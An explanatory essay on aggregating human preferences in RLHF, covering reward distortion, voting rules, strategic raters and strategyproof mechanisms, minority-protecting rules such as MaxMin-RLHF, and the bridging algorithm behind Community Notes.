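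Now suppose that Z appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as X or Y. The reward model then learns about X and Y almost entirely from comparisons with Z, which both almost always lose. Y wins slightly more often because one person in a thousand strongly favours it, so it gets the higher reward and RLHF trains the language model to produce it. Nash learning compares the responses that the model can produce, so it chooses X.

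In examples like this, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited whatever the value of β. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this theory.

However, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. When RLHF caps extreme rewards, its distortion is roughly proportional to β × B for a representative range of penalties. Here B is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of how many times more common a response can be in one source than in the other. A tenfold mismatch gives a B of 2.3, and a thousandfold mismatch gives 6.9. If there is no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

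Oko and colleagues conclude that RLHF doesn't usually fail just because people disagree. This seems to be the right reading of the theory, and it suggests that developers can take a fairly easy precaution by collecting comparisons between responses from the model they are about to train, rather than reusing data from a very different one.

Smaller losses don't require such extreme conditions. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people:

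| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average. But if the share of response 3 in the comparison data rises from 2% to 4%, direct preference optimisation switches from favouring response 2 to favouring response 1, even with unlimited data.

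Shirali and colleagues also looked at a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice in each group (Republicans, Democrats and everyone else), while average reward favoured "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed Borda's top answer. The rewards were inferred from how many people in each group gave each answer, so the example shows that the two rules can disagree on realistic data, but not how much anyone would lose.

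AI leaderboards can have the same problem. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, and Gölz and colleagues point out that its top model could be much less useful on average than another listed model. With a maximal lottery, one would still need to decide which votes to pool. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) calculated maximal lotteries for different kinds of prompts from 17,480 votes on 15 models. For English prompts without code, mathematics or detailed instructions, the lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. For English coding prompts, it chose DeepSeek R1 71% of the time.

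### How a KL penalty affects voting properties

Most theory about voting rules in RLHF leaves out the KL penalty. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) includes it, and proves that the penalty improves the axiomatic properties of maximal lotteries, while Borda still fails key requirements with a penalty.

One likely reason is that the penalty makes maximal lotteries less sensitive to small changes. With only two responses and no penalty, raising A's share of the vote from 49.9% to 50.1% changes its probability from 0 to 100%. If the reference model produces both equally often, the penalised equilibrium instead gives A a probability of

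σ((A's share of the vote − ½) / λ).

With λ = 0.1, the same change in votes raises A's probability only from 49.75% to 50.25%. If 60% voted for A, its probability would be 73%.

This stability should also help with near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a response don't affect an ordinary maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. With a penalty, exact copies still make no difference if the reference model divides the response's probability among them. Very close copies should make very little difference, because the penalised result changes only gradually as the votes change.

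For Borda, the penalty acts after the reward model has combined the preferences. In the 60/40 electorate, B's fitted reward was 0.31 higher than A's, so training multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.31/λ). A stronger penalty (larger λ) brings this factor closer to 1 but never below it. Deleting C from the data still makes A the favourite.

The penalty isn't free for maximal lotteries either. It pulls the result towards the reference model, whose tendencies may not match anyone's preferences.

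### Information that would reduce the loss

The bound applies to every rule when each person answers only one comparison. If each person answers two or more comparisons, it still applies to any rule, such as Borda or maximal lotteries, that gives little probability to an option that loses to all others. But a rule that tracks which answers came from the same person might do better.

In the population where 2.5% of people love S, we could ask each person to compare S with one response and then with another. If everyone were indifferent and their two answers were independent, 25% would choose S both times. In this population the figure is 25.6%, because the people who love S nearly always choose it twice. Ratings would be much more informative. The table shows roughly how many people must answer before the signal is twice its standard error.

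| What each person provides | People needed to detect that S is special |
|---|---|
| One comparison | No number is enough |
| Two comparisons, recorded as coming from the same person | 20,000 |
| Exact utilities for S and one other response | 440 |

The numbers would be lower if more people loved S. The last row also assumes perfect ratings, but real ratings are noisy, and using them brings back the problem of comparing people. Still, a project that can collect even rough ratings probably shouldn't rely on single comparisons when it expects strong minority preferences.

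Halpern and colleagues describe several other options. If people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, then under mild conditions two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can do the same in a related model. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is.

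This information is useful even to someone who rejects average utility as the goal. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. A single comparison per person can't support that choice, because it doesn't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is divided.

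### What changes when we know who answered

Shirali and colleagues prove that without any information about the raters, no method can reliably learn which response has the highest average reward. This holds for any continuous model of how people choose, even with only two responses and two types of people. They then work out what is possible with different amounts of rater information.

With a little information, we can correct most of the error when disagreement is moderate. Suppose half the population has a reward difference of 2 between X and Y, and the other half is indifferent, so the average difference is 1. X wins 69% of comparisons. A standard Bradley–Terry fit interprets this as an average difference of 0.80, because disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%. A better approximation for the win rate is

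σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V,

where d is the average difference, V is the variance of the difference across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In this example V is 1, and solving for d gives 1.03, much closer to the truth.

Anonymous answers don't reveal V, but pairs of answers from the same person can, so the method needs each comparison to come with another by the same rater. It needs no other information about the rater. Shirali and colleagues build this correction into direct preference optimisation. In their experiments, it worked better when they made it stronger than the theory suggests.

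The correction is only approximate, so some error remains even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues show how to remove this error when the types are known and every type has answered every comparison. Their method trains the language model directly and is consistent, meaning that it converges to the best model as data grows, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree.

In the example above, unanimous answers are enough to recover the average reward difference, even though the two types differ. Both types choose X with probability 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44, and both choose Y with probability 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. The ratio of these probabilities is e² before rounding, and its logarithm is 2, the sum of the two reward differences. Dividing by two, the number of types, gives an average of exactly 1.

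The disadvantage is that comparisons on which the types disagree are wasted. Here the types agree half the time, but if their reward differences were 5 and −4, they would agree on only 2.4% of comparisons. With ten types who were all indifferent, only 0.2% of answers would be unanimous. Sampling error would therefore be largest when there are many types or when they strongly disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent method of this kind can use the comparisons without unanimous answers.

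A developer can avoid this trade-off by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards. This uses all the data, but it takes more compute and storage. The developer must also sort people into types correctly and decide how to compare one type's rewards with another's.

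## Raters who exaggerate or misreport

The methods described so far assume that raters report their real views, even if some are careless or mistaken. But a rater who knows how the project combines answers can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying.

Suppose five raters hold the views −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −5 to 5, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own view. The mean is 1. If the last rater reports 5 instead of 3, the mean rises to 1.4, which that rater prefers. The median (the middle answer) stays at 1.

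In a group of 100, the same lie moves the mean by only 0.02. But if 10% of the raters each add 2 points to their answers, the mean moves by 0.2, whether there are 100 raters or a million. A larger pool therefore protects against a lone exaggerator but not against a fixed share of raters who exaggerate. Pulling the mean towards a prior doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. With γ = 0.5, the first lie moves the result by 0.2 instead of 0.4, but honest answers also lose half their influence.

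If all five raters exaggerate as much as benefits them, the raters at −1 and 0 report −5 and the other three report 5. The mean is 1 again, and nobody can gain by changing their answer. But the reported opinions are split between two extremes, even though everyone's real view was within 2 points of the mean.

*Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms* (2015) cites a result that, when participants are strategic, an estimate can become less accurate as their number grows, even with the best linear estimator.

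### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

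Borda is easy to manipulate. In the 60/40 electorate, where 60% rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, B wins with a Borda score of 0.7 to A's 0.6. If just over a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls below 0.6 and A wins.

B's supporters can retaliate. If all of A's supporters report A, C, B, and B's supporters respond by reporting C, B, A, then C wins with a score of 0.7, even though it is nobody's true first choice and the majority's true last choice.

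Because a standard reward model follows the Borda ranking, raters in RLHF can have the same incentive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes this point to Siththaranjan and colleagues, and argues that collecting feedback is therefore partly a problem of designing incentives.

In a lecture on the theorem, Shah gives two ways around it: using chance and restricting the preferences that voters can have.

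### Medians and phantom answers

The best-known restriction is that preferences are single-peaked. Each person has an ideal point on a line and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. This seems reasonable for a room's temperature, but it fails for someone who thinks partial medical advice from a chatbot is worse than either full advice or none.

With single-peaked preferences, the median is strategyproof. If the other four raters in the first example answer −1, 0, 1 and 2, the fifth can only place the median between 0 and 1. If the fifth rater's honest answer is 3, reporting it gives a median of 1, the closest available result to 3.

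The Victorian statistician Francis Galton preferred the median for a similar reason. He complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", according to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of Galton.

Hervé Moulin found all the rules of this kind in 1980. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) restates his theorem for n raters. A rule is strategyproof, treats raters equally and never goes outside the range of their answers if and only if it is the median of the n answers and n − 1 fixed "phantom" answers.

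Phantoms are a bit like the imaginary raters in a Bayesian prior, because the project chooses them before anyone answers. For five raters, two phantoms at each end of the scale give the ordinary median. Phantoms at −3, −1, 1 and 3 give the same result as averaging does when all raters exaggerate as much as is useful to them, but without anyone having to misreport.

The median is less efficient than the mean when raters are honest. For normally distributed answers, its squared error is about π/2 times as large, so it needs about 57% more raters to be as accurate. When opinions are lopsided, adding raters doesn't remove all of the error. If 51% of people answer −5 and 49% answer 5, the mean is −0.1 but the median is −5.

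Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, with many raters, the median can differ from the mean by up to half the length of the scale, and that the best choice of phantoms reduces this maximum to a quarter. Spacing the phantoms evenly along the scale achieves this, and gives exactly −0.1 in the 51/49 example. Knowing the prior can help further, as *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple Choice Questions* (2020) found in experiments on a related problem.

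### A median-based version of RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to influence the trained model. The paper assumes that each rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that the developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons.

In one of their examples, restated in terms of detail and warmth, the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response X scores 0.5 on both features, while Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. X has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, X's apparent total falls to 0.5, so Y wins and the first rater's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

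A single rater can do far more damage by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this destroys almost all of the welfare that one existing method would otherwise achieve.

Preventing manipulation completely can also greatly reduce the average reward. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters provably achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, so the loss gets worse as the group grows. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and an eleventh response is worth 0.99 to everyone. Choosing the eleventh gives an average reward of 0.99. Letting one rater decide gives an average of 0.1, even if the developer picks that rater at random.

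Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore aim for a method that leaves only a small incentive to lie:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour.

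The bound on the welfare loss has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). The first shrinks as raters join, but the second grows unless each rater also makes more comparisons. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, or eight times as many in total.

The guarantees hold only under strong assumptions. One is that the developer can adjust each feature independently, but making a response more detailed usually makes it longer. Under this assumption, and with perfect estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, so the strength of raters' preferences doesn't affect the result.

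The welfare bound also relies on the median being close to the mean in large groups, which is true for symmetric preferences but not for lopsided ones. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the median is −1 and the mean is 3.2, so the method would leave the information out however many people gave feedback.

### Charging raters for their influence

Another approach is to make raters worse off if they lie. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask raters what probability they would give each of two answers. They consider a rule that takes the lowest probability any rater gives each answer, then rescales the two numbers to add up to 100%.

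Suppose one rater gives the first answer 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33%. By reporting 87% instead, that rater can raise the result to exactly 60%, however many other raters there are. With a plain average of 100 raters, the same exaggeration would raise the result by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. It picks the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's answers and charges each rater for the extra distance their answer causes the others. The table applies this, using squared distance, to the rater in the first example whose real view is 3.

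| Report | Result | Rater's own loss | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 1.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.56 | 3.24 | 5.80 |

Exaggerating still brings the result closer to 3, but the higher charge outweighs the benefit. Park and colleagues prove that under such charges a rater can never do better than by reporting honestly, and that the result maximises total welfare as they define it. They suggest that governments could collect the charges as taxes, or that AI companies could use negative payments.

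Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. The charges also fall mainly on people with unusual views, even if they report them honestly. In this example, the rater at 1 pays nothing, while the raters at −1 and 3 pay 1 each. Crowdworkers might reasonably object to losing pay because they disagree with others.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes for questions whose answers nobody can check. One, output agreement, pays raters for giving the same answer as someone else. This can discourage careless answers, but it also gives a dissenter a reason to guess what others will say.

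### Random dictatorship

The other way to get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to use chance. In a random dictatorship, the developer picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Raters gain nothing by lying, because their answers matter only if they are picked, and then they want the developer to choose their real favourite.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLHF can approach a random dictatorship. In the paper's model, the trained system chooses between the pairs of responses that raters saw, with the probabilities the reward model predicts. Everyone's expected welfare is then the same as if the developer picked a random rater for each pair and copied that person's choice. If raters always choose the response they prefer, and each has the same share of the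 labels on every pair, this is equivalent to a random dictatorship and is strategyproof.

This is consistent with the Borda example. In this model, someone who falsely ranks C above B makes the system choose C more often when the options are B and C, which hurts the liar. But RLHF usually trains a chatbot to favour the highest-scoring response overall, so lowering B's score can help the liar.

Even in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, raters benefit from exaggerating when choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who prefers X to Y by 1 point chooses X only 73% of the time. If that rater chose X every time, their preference would appear stronger and they would have more influence.

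It's hard to call this lying, since raters are usually told to choose the better response. But if everyone does it, their choices no longer show how strong their preferences are, which worsens the distortion described earlier.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss under a random dictatorship has no limit. The loss is largest when a few people care strongly about something and most weakly prefer the opposite. They also estimate the loss on four datasets by fitting preferences to people's choices and measuring welfare relative to a random choice between the two options.

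| Dataset | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The gaps are in percentage points, so a gap of 60 means people split 80 to 20 on average. The loss is larger where people are more divided, because a random rater is then more likely to disagree with the majority.

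### Can raters game a learned aggregator?

A random dictatorship can give raters unequal weights, but Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the weights must not depend on what raters report. Methods that learn weights from raters' past answers break this condition.

Raters could exploit weighting by 1/variance. In the earlier example, an honest minority rater's answers were 4 points from the average and a majority rater's were 1 point away, so the minority rater got a sixteenth of the majority rater's weight. Suppose a minority rater instead copies the majority on nine questions out of ten and answers honestly on the one they care about most. Their mean squared error falls from 16 to 2.5, which raises their weight to 40% of a majority rater's. They then have 6.4 times as much influence on that question as they would by answering every question honestly, and the project loses their real views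 on the other nine.

Some weighting methods try to encourage honesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that adjusts raters' weights over time to identify the most accurate rater and reward truthful reporting. Like other skill-based weighting, it is best suited to questions with a right answer.

The neural network in the Thai survey experiment could probably correct for steady exaggeration. If someone always adds 2 points, the network can learn this just as it learns that someone is harsh. But it doesn't receive the question's topic, so it couldn't correct for a rater who exaggerates only on some topics, such as immigration. If the target group exaggerates too, the network will learn to predict the exaggerated answers.

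Predict-each-worker gives some protection against blocs because it gives less weight to raters whose answers are closely correlated. Members of a careful bloc could get around this by answering differently from one another on questions they don't care about.

### Evidence from real raters

Most of this research examines what raters could gain by misreporting, not what they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues and Park and colleagues use proofs and constructed examples, and the losses in the table above come from fitted preferences, not observed manipulation. Ghafouri and colleagues did find biased answers in real RLHF data, but they measured inconsistency, which is more likely to come from weak or unformed opinions, since someone trying to steer a model would have good reason to answer consistently.

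Manipulation is probably less of a concern with paid crowdworkers, who may not know the aggregation rule and often have little stake in the result. It seems more likely when anyone can join and participants care about the outcome, as with coordinated voting on Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts.

AI companies that learn from their own users are closer to this second case. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting feedback from unvetted users, using known differences in quality between models. This could identify people who click at random, but a strategic user could avoid detection by answering honestly on most prompts and lying about a few.

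A project could test for exaggeration fairly cheaply by asking people about a decision that affects them, telling a random half that the mean answer will decide it and the other half that the median will. If the first group used the ends of the scale more often, the difference would show how much people exaggerate when it helps them get the result they want.

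## One answer that protects minorities or requires agreement across groups

In the earlier example of a college-advice chatbot, majority rule, Borda and the median all leave out the Pell Grant information that a low-income minority needs. Average utility includes it, but only because the benefit is so large. Two other kinds of rule also give everyone the same answer but take more account of groups. One picks the answer that is best for the worst-off group, and the other picks answers with support from people who usually disagree.

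### Maximising the welfare of the worst-off group

The maximin rule chooses the option that gives the worst-off group the highest expected utility. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, unlike strict equality, the rule allows some groups to have more than others as long as the worst-off group benefits.

Maximin compares levels of welfare, not gains and losses. Suppose the chatbot is worth 50 to well-off students without the grant information and 49 with it, and is worth 10 to low-income students without it and 30 with it. The lowest level is 10 without the information and 30 with it, so maximin favours including it. But if we know only that the first group loses 1 point and the second gains 20, and we score leaving the information out as zero for both groups, the lowest number is −1 with the information and 0 without it, so maximin favours leaving it out.

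Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the rule to language models. Their method doesn't need to know in advance which group each rater belongs to, but the developer has to choose the number of groups. It uses a version of expectation maximisation, the technique behind the Dawid–Skene method:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable.
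3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Train the language model in rounds. In each round, work out which group's average reward is currently lowest, and update the language model to raise it.

Step 4 aims for the language model π that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the second term is the usual KL penalty. Once the worst-off group overtakes another, training switches to the group that is now at the bottom.

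In a first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a fairly easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

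The second experiment used Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 simulating 60 raters from two groups. The sorting procedure put every rater in the right group after four rounds. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging on each group's behalf, preferred the trained model to the original.

| Method and ratio of group A to group B | Reward accuracy, A | Reward accuracy, B | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
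|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

With a ratio of 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance. MaxMin-RLHF did much better for group B, but it seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fair comparison is with the first row. It still led by 1.5 points for group A and 8 for group B. The test had only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of roughly 7 points, so the experiment is better evidence that a single reward model can fail a minority than that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this.

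### What later work found

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF when the worst-off group is also small. In its version of the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards would have given 0.808.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
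|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |

With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did nearly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%. This is because of sampling error, since each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, the method has only 100 to learn the minority's preferences from. The accuracy of a rule that gives priority to the worst-off group is limited by how accurately that group's preferences are estimated.

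SharedRep-RLHF, their alternative, uses everyone's comparisons to learn which features of a response matter, and each group's own comparisons to learn how much that group cares about them. This helps when groups have something in common, as with short reviews here. On a second task, grade-school maths problems, it did better than MaxMin-RLHF for minorities of 10% or less, but worse at 15% and 20%.

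Collecting more comparisons can't determine the zero point of a group's rewards. MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' learned rewards directly, so which group counts as the worst-off can depend on an arbitrary constant unless the developer sets a common zero. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical criticisms that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

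Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF must serve a group less well than a model trained for that group alone could, and that the shortfall is larger for smaller or more unusual groups. But any single model, including one trained by maximin, has this problem when groups want opposite things. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives welfare guarantees to every group at once by letting the responses differ between groups.

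### A tiny group with extreme preferences

Suppose 1% of a population gets very little from either of two responses:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for the 99% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Utility for the 1% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average utility | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Lowest utility | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Maximin chooses Y. This gives each member of the small group 0.05 more and everyone else 0.70 less, so the total loss is almost 1,400 times the total gain. Maximin would still choose Y if the small group were one person in a million. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that when the objective is the lowest welfare of any individual, a single person with a welfare of 0 determines its value regardless of how everyone else is doing.

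Average utility has the opposite weakness. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers groups of 99% and 1% with completely different preferences, and finds that maximising total welfare means following the larger group entirely.

There are rules in between. Prioritarian rules add up everyone's utility but give more weight to people who have less. One family of such rules maximises the average of

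u^ρ / ρ,

where u is a person's utility. With ρ = 1 this is average utility, and as ρ becomes more and more negative it approaches maximin. In the example, the rule still chooses X at ρ = −3 but switches to Y at ρ = −4. If the small group were 0.1% of the population, the switch would come between −5 and −6. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which uses this family to decide whose feedback to collect, proves that when ρ is negative enough, the weights given to different people stop affecting the choice. A developer who wants group size to count for something therefore has to stop well short of maximin.

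Critics say that maximin lets a few people decide for everyone. The usual reply draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that we should choose principles for society as if we didn't know which position in it we would have. Someone choosing this way might want to make the worst position as good as possible. On this view, the 1% get priority because they have the least, not because they decide for everyone. Anyone else in their place would get the same priority, and the 99% still end up with twice as much as the 1%.

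Harsanyi, whose theorem supports average utility, thought that a person who was equally likely to be anyone should maximise expected utility. In this example, that means accepting a 1% risk of getting 0.05 instead of 0.10 in return for a 99% chance of getting 0.90 instead of 0.20. Few people seem likely to refuse.

Rawls's own principle is narrower than maximin over preferences. It applies to a society's basic institutions and measures people's position by goods such as income and opportunities, not by how satisfied they are. He also expected people to take some responsibility for their tastes. So a Rawlsian could give priority to low-income students who need information about grants, but not to a few users who strongly dislike a chatbot's cheerful tone. This answers the objection quite well, but it doesn't support MaxMin-RLHF as it stands, because we can't tell from preference comparisons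 whether a low reward reflects hardship or taste.

Maximin also gives groups a strong incentive to exaggerate, since it optimises only for the group that appears to be worst off. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the population, because groups usually become smaller and more extreme as their number increases.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm determines which ones the public sees. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so the algorithm selects notes that people with different views find helpful, an approach researchers call bridging.

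Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is an overall mean term.
- i_u, the rater's intercept, is high for raters who find most notes helpful.
- i_n, the note's intercept, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it.
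- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the algorithm learns whatever viewpoints best explain the differences in how people vote. It receives no labels marking raters as liberal or conservative.

The algorithm chooses these numbers to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. It then gives each note a provisional label, drops raters whose early ratings matched the labels less than 66% of the time and people whose own notes did badly, and refits the model without them. In 2022 these filters removed about half of the raters, probably including some sincere dissenters.

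X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if the intercept is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between are labelled "needs more ratings". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and thresholds for the current core model. The full system has other rules, such as a limit of 0.5 on the size of a note's viewpoint.

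### A worked example

Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and they fall into two camps with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. Three notes have ten ratings each. The table gives the best-fitting intercepts if we hold the raters' generosity and viewpoints fixed and count the penalty once per rating.

| Note | First camp | Second camp | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note's intercept | Shown? |
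|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 helpful | 2 not helpful | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.28 | No |
| Q | 3 helpful, 1 somewhat, 1 not | 3 helpful, 1 somewhat, 1 not | 0.70 | 0 | 0.43 | Yes |
| R | 10 helpful | No ratings | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 | No |

P has a higher average than Q, but the model attributes most of P's support to viewpoint. P's intercept is close to the mean of the two camps' averages (1 and 0) minus μ, so the second camp has almost as much influence as the first despite being outnumbered four to one. Borda also penalises divisive options, but it gives a camp with 80% of the raters 80% of the influence.

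R shows why the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints. When all the ratings come from one camp, we can't tell from the data whether the note is good or just partisan. The higher penalty on intercepts makes the model attribute more of the ratings to partisanship. If both penalties were 0.03, R's intercept would be 0.63, and X would show a note that only one side had seen.

This regularisation doesn't fade as ratings come in, unlike the pull of a prior on an average. For a note like Q with evenly balanced ratings, the intercept is (average − μ)/1.15 whether the note has ten ratings or ten thousand.

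The rule also doesn't quite require both camps to agree. Suppose the camps supplied equal numbers of ratings, and 95% of one camp and 45% of the other found a note helpful. The intercept would again be 0.43 and the note's viewpoint would be 0.45, which is within the limit, so X would show the note even though most of the second camp didn't find it helpful.

The algorithm allows for only one dimension of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting and expects to add dimensions as the data grows. Until then, a note that unites the two main camps can count as bridging even if it divides people along another line, such as religion or nationality.

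### Is bridging better than a majority?

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, compared bridging with Birdwatch's original rule, which showed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some of them misleading tweets with a note and others the same tweets without one. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the original rule, which was no better than the average note in the survey. Compared with the baselines, about 3 percentage points more Democrats and 10 points more Republicans found the bridging notes helpful.

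The 41% figure is probably too high. The survey covered only 38 notes, and the team used it to choose between several algorithms, which favours an algorithm that did well by chance. In a second survey in April 2022, with new notes and 15,935 people, the reduction was 26%. Those notes had to meet a lower standard than the one for public display, which may explain part of the drop, but the second survey didn't retest the old rule. There is reasonable evidence that bridging appeals to both sides better than a supermajority does, but weaker evidence that it corrects more false beliefs.

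The notes that do appear seem reliable. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. It also cites research that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared.

### Few notes appear, and most appear late

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X was showing 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025. X had labelled 4.0% unhelpful, and the remaining 88.1% needed more ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared.

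Notes are also slow. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note. Posts typically get half of their reposts within about 6 hours, so most of the audience has already seen the post by the time the note appears.

AI has increased the supply of Community Notes. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and a year later 86% more notes were shown per day. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that about 877,000 notes were written in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that in June 2026 their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown while using 22% of the ratings. People still decide which notes appear, so raters' time is now the main limit on how many are shown.

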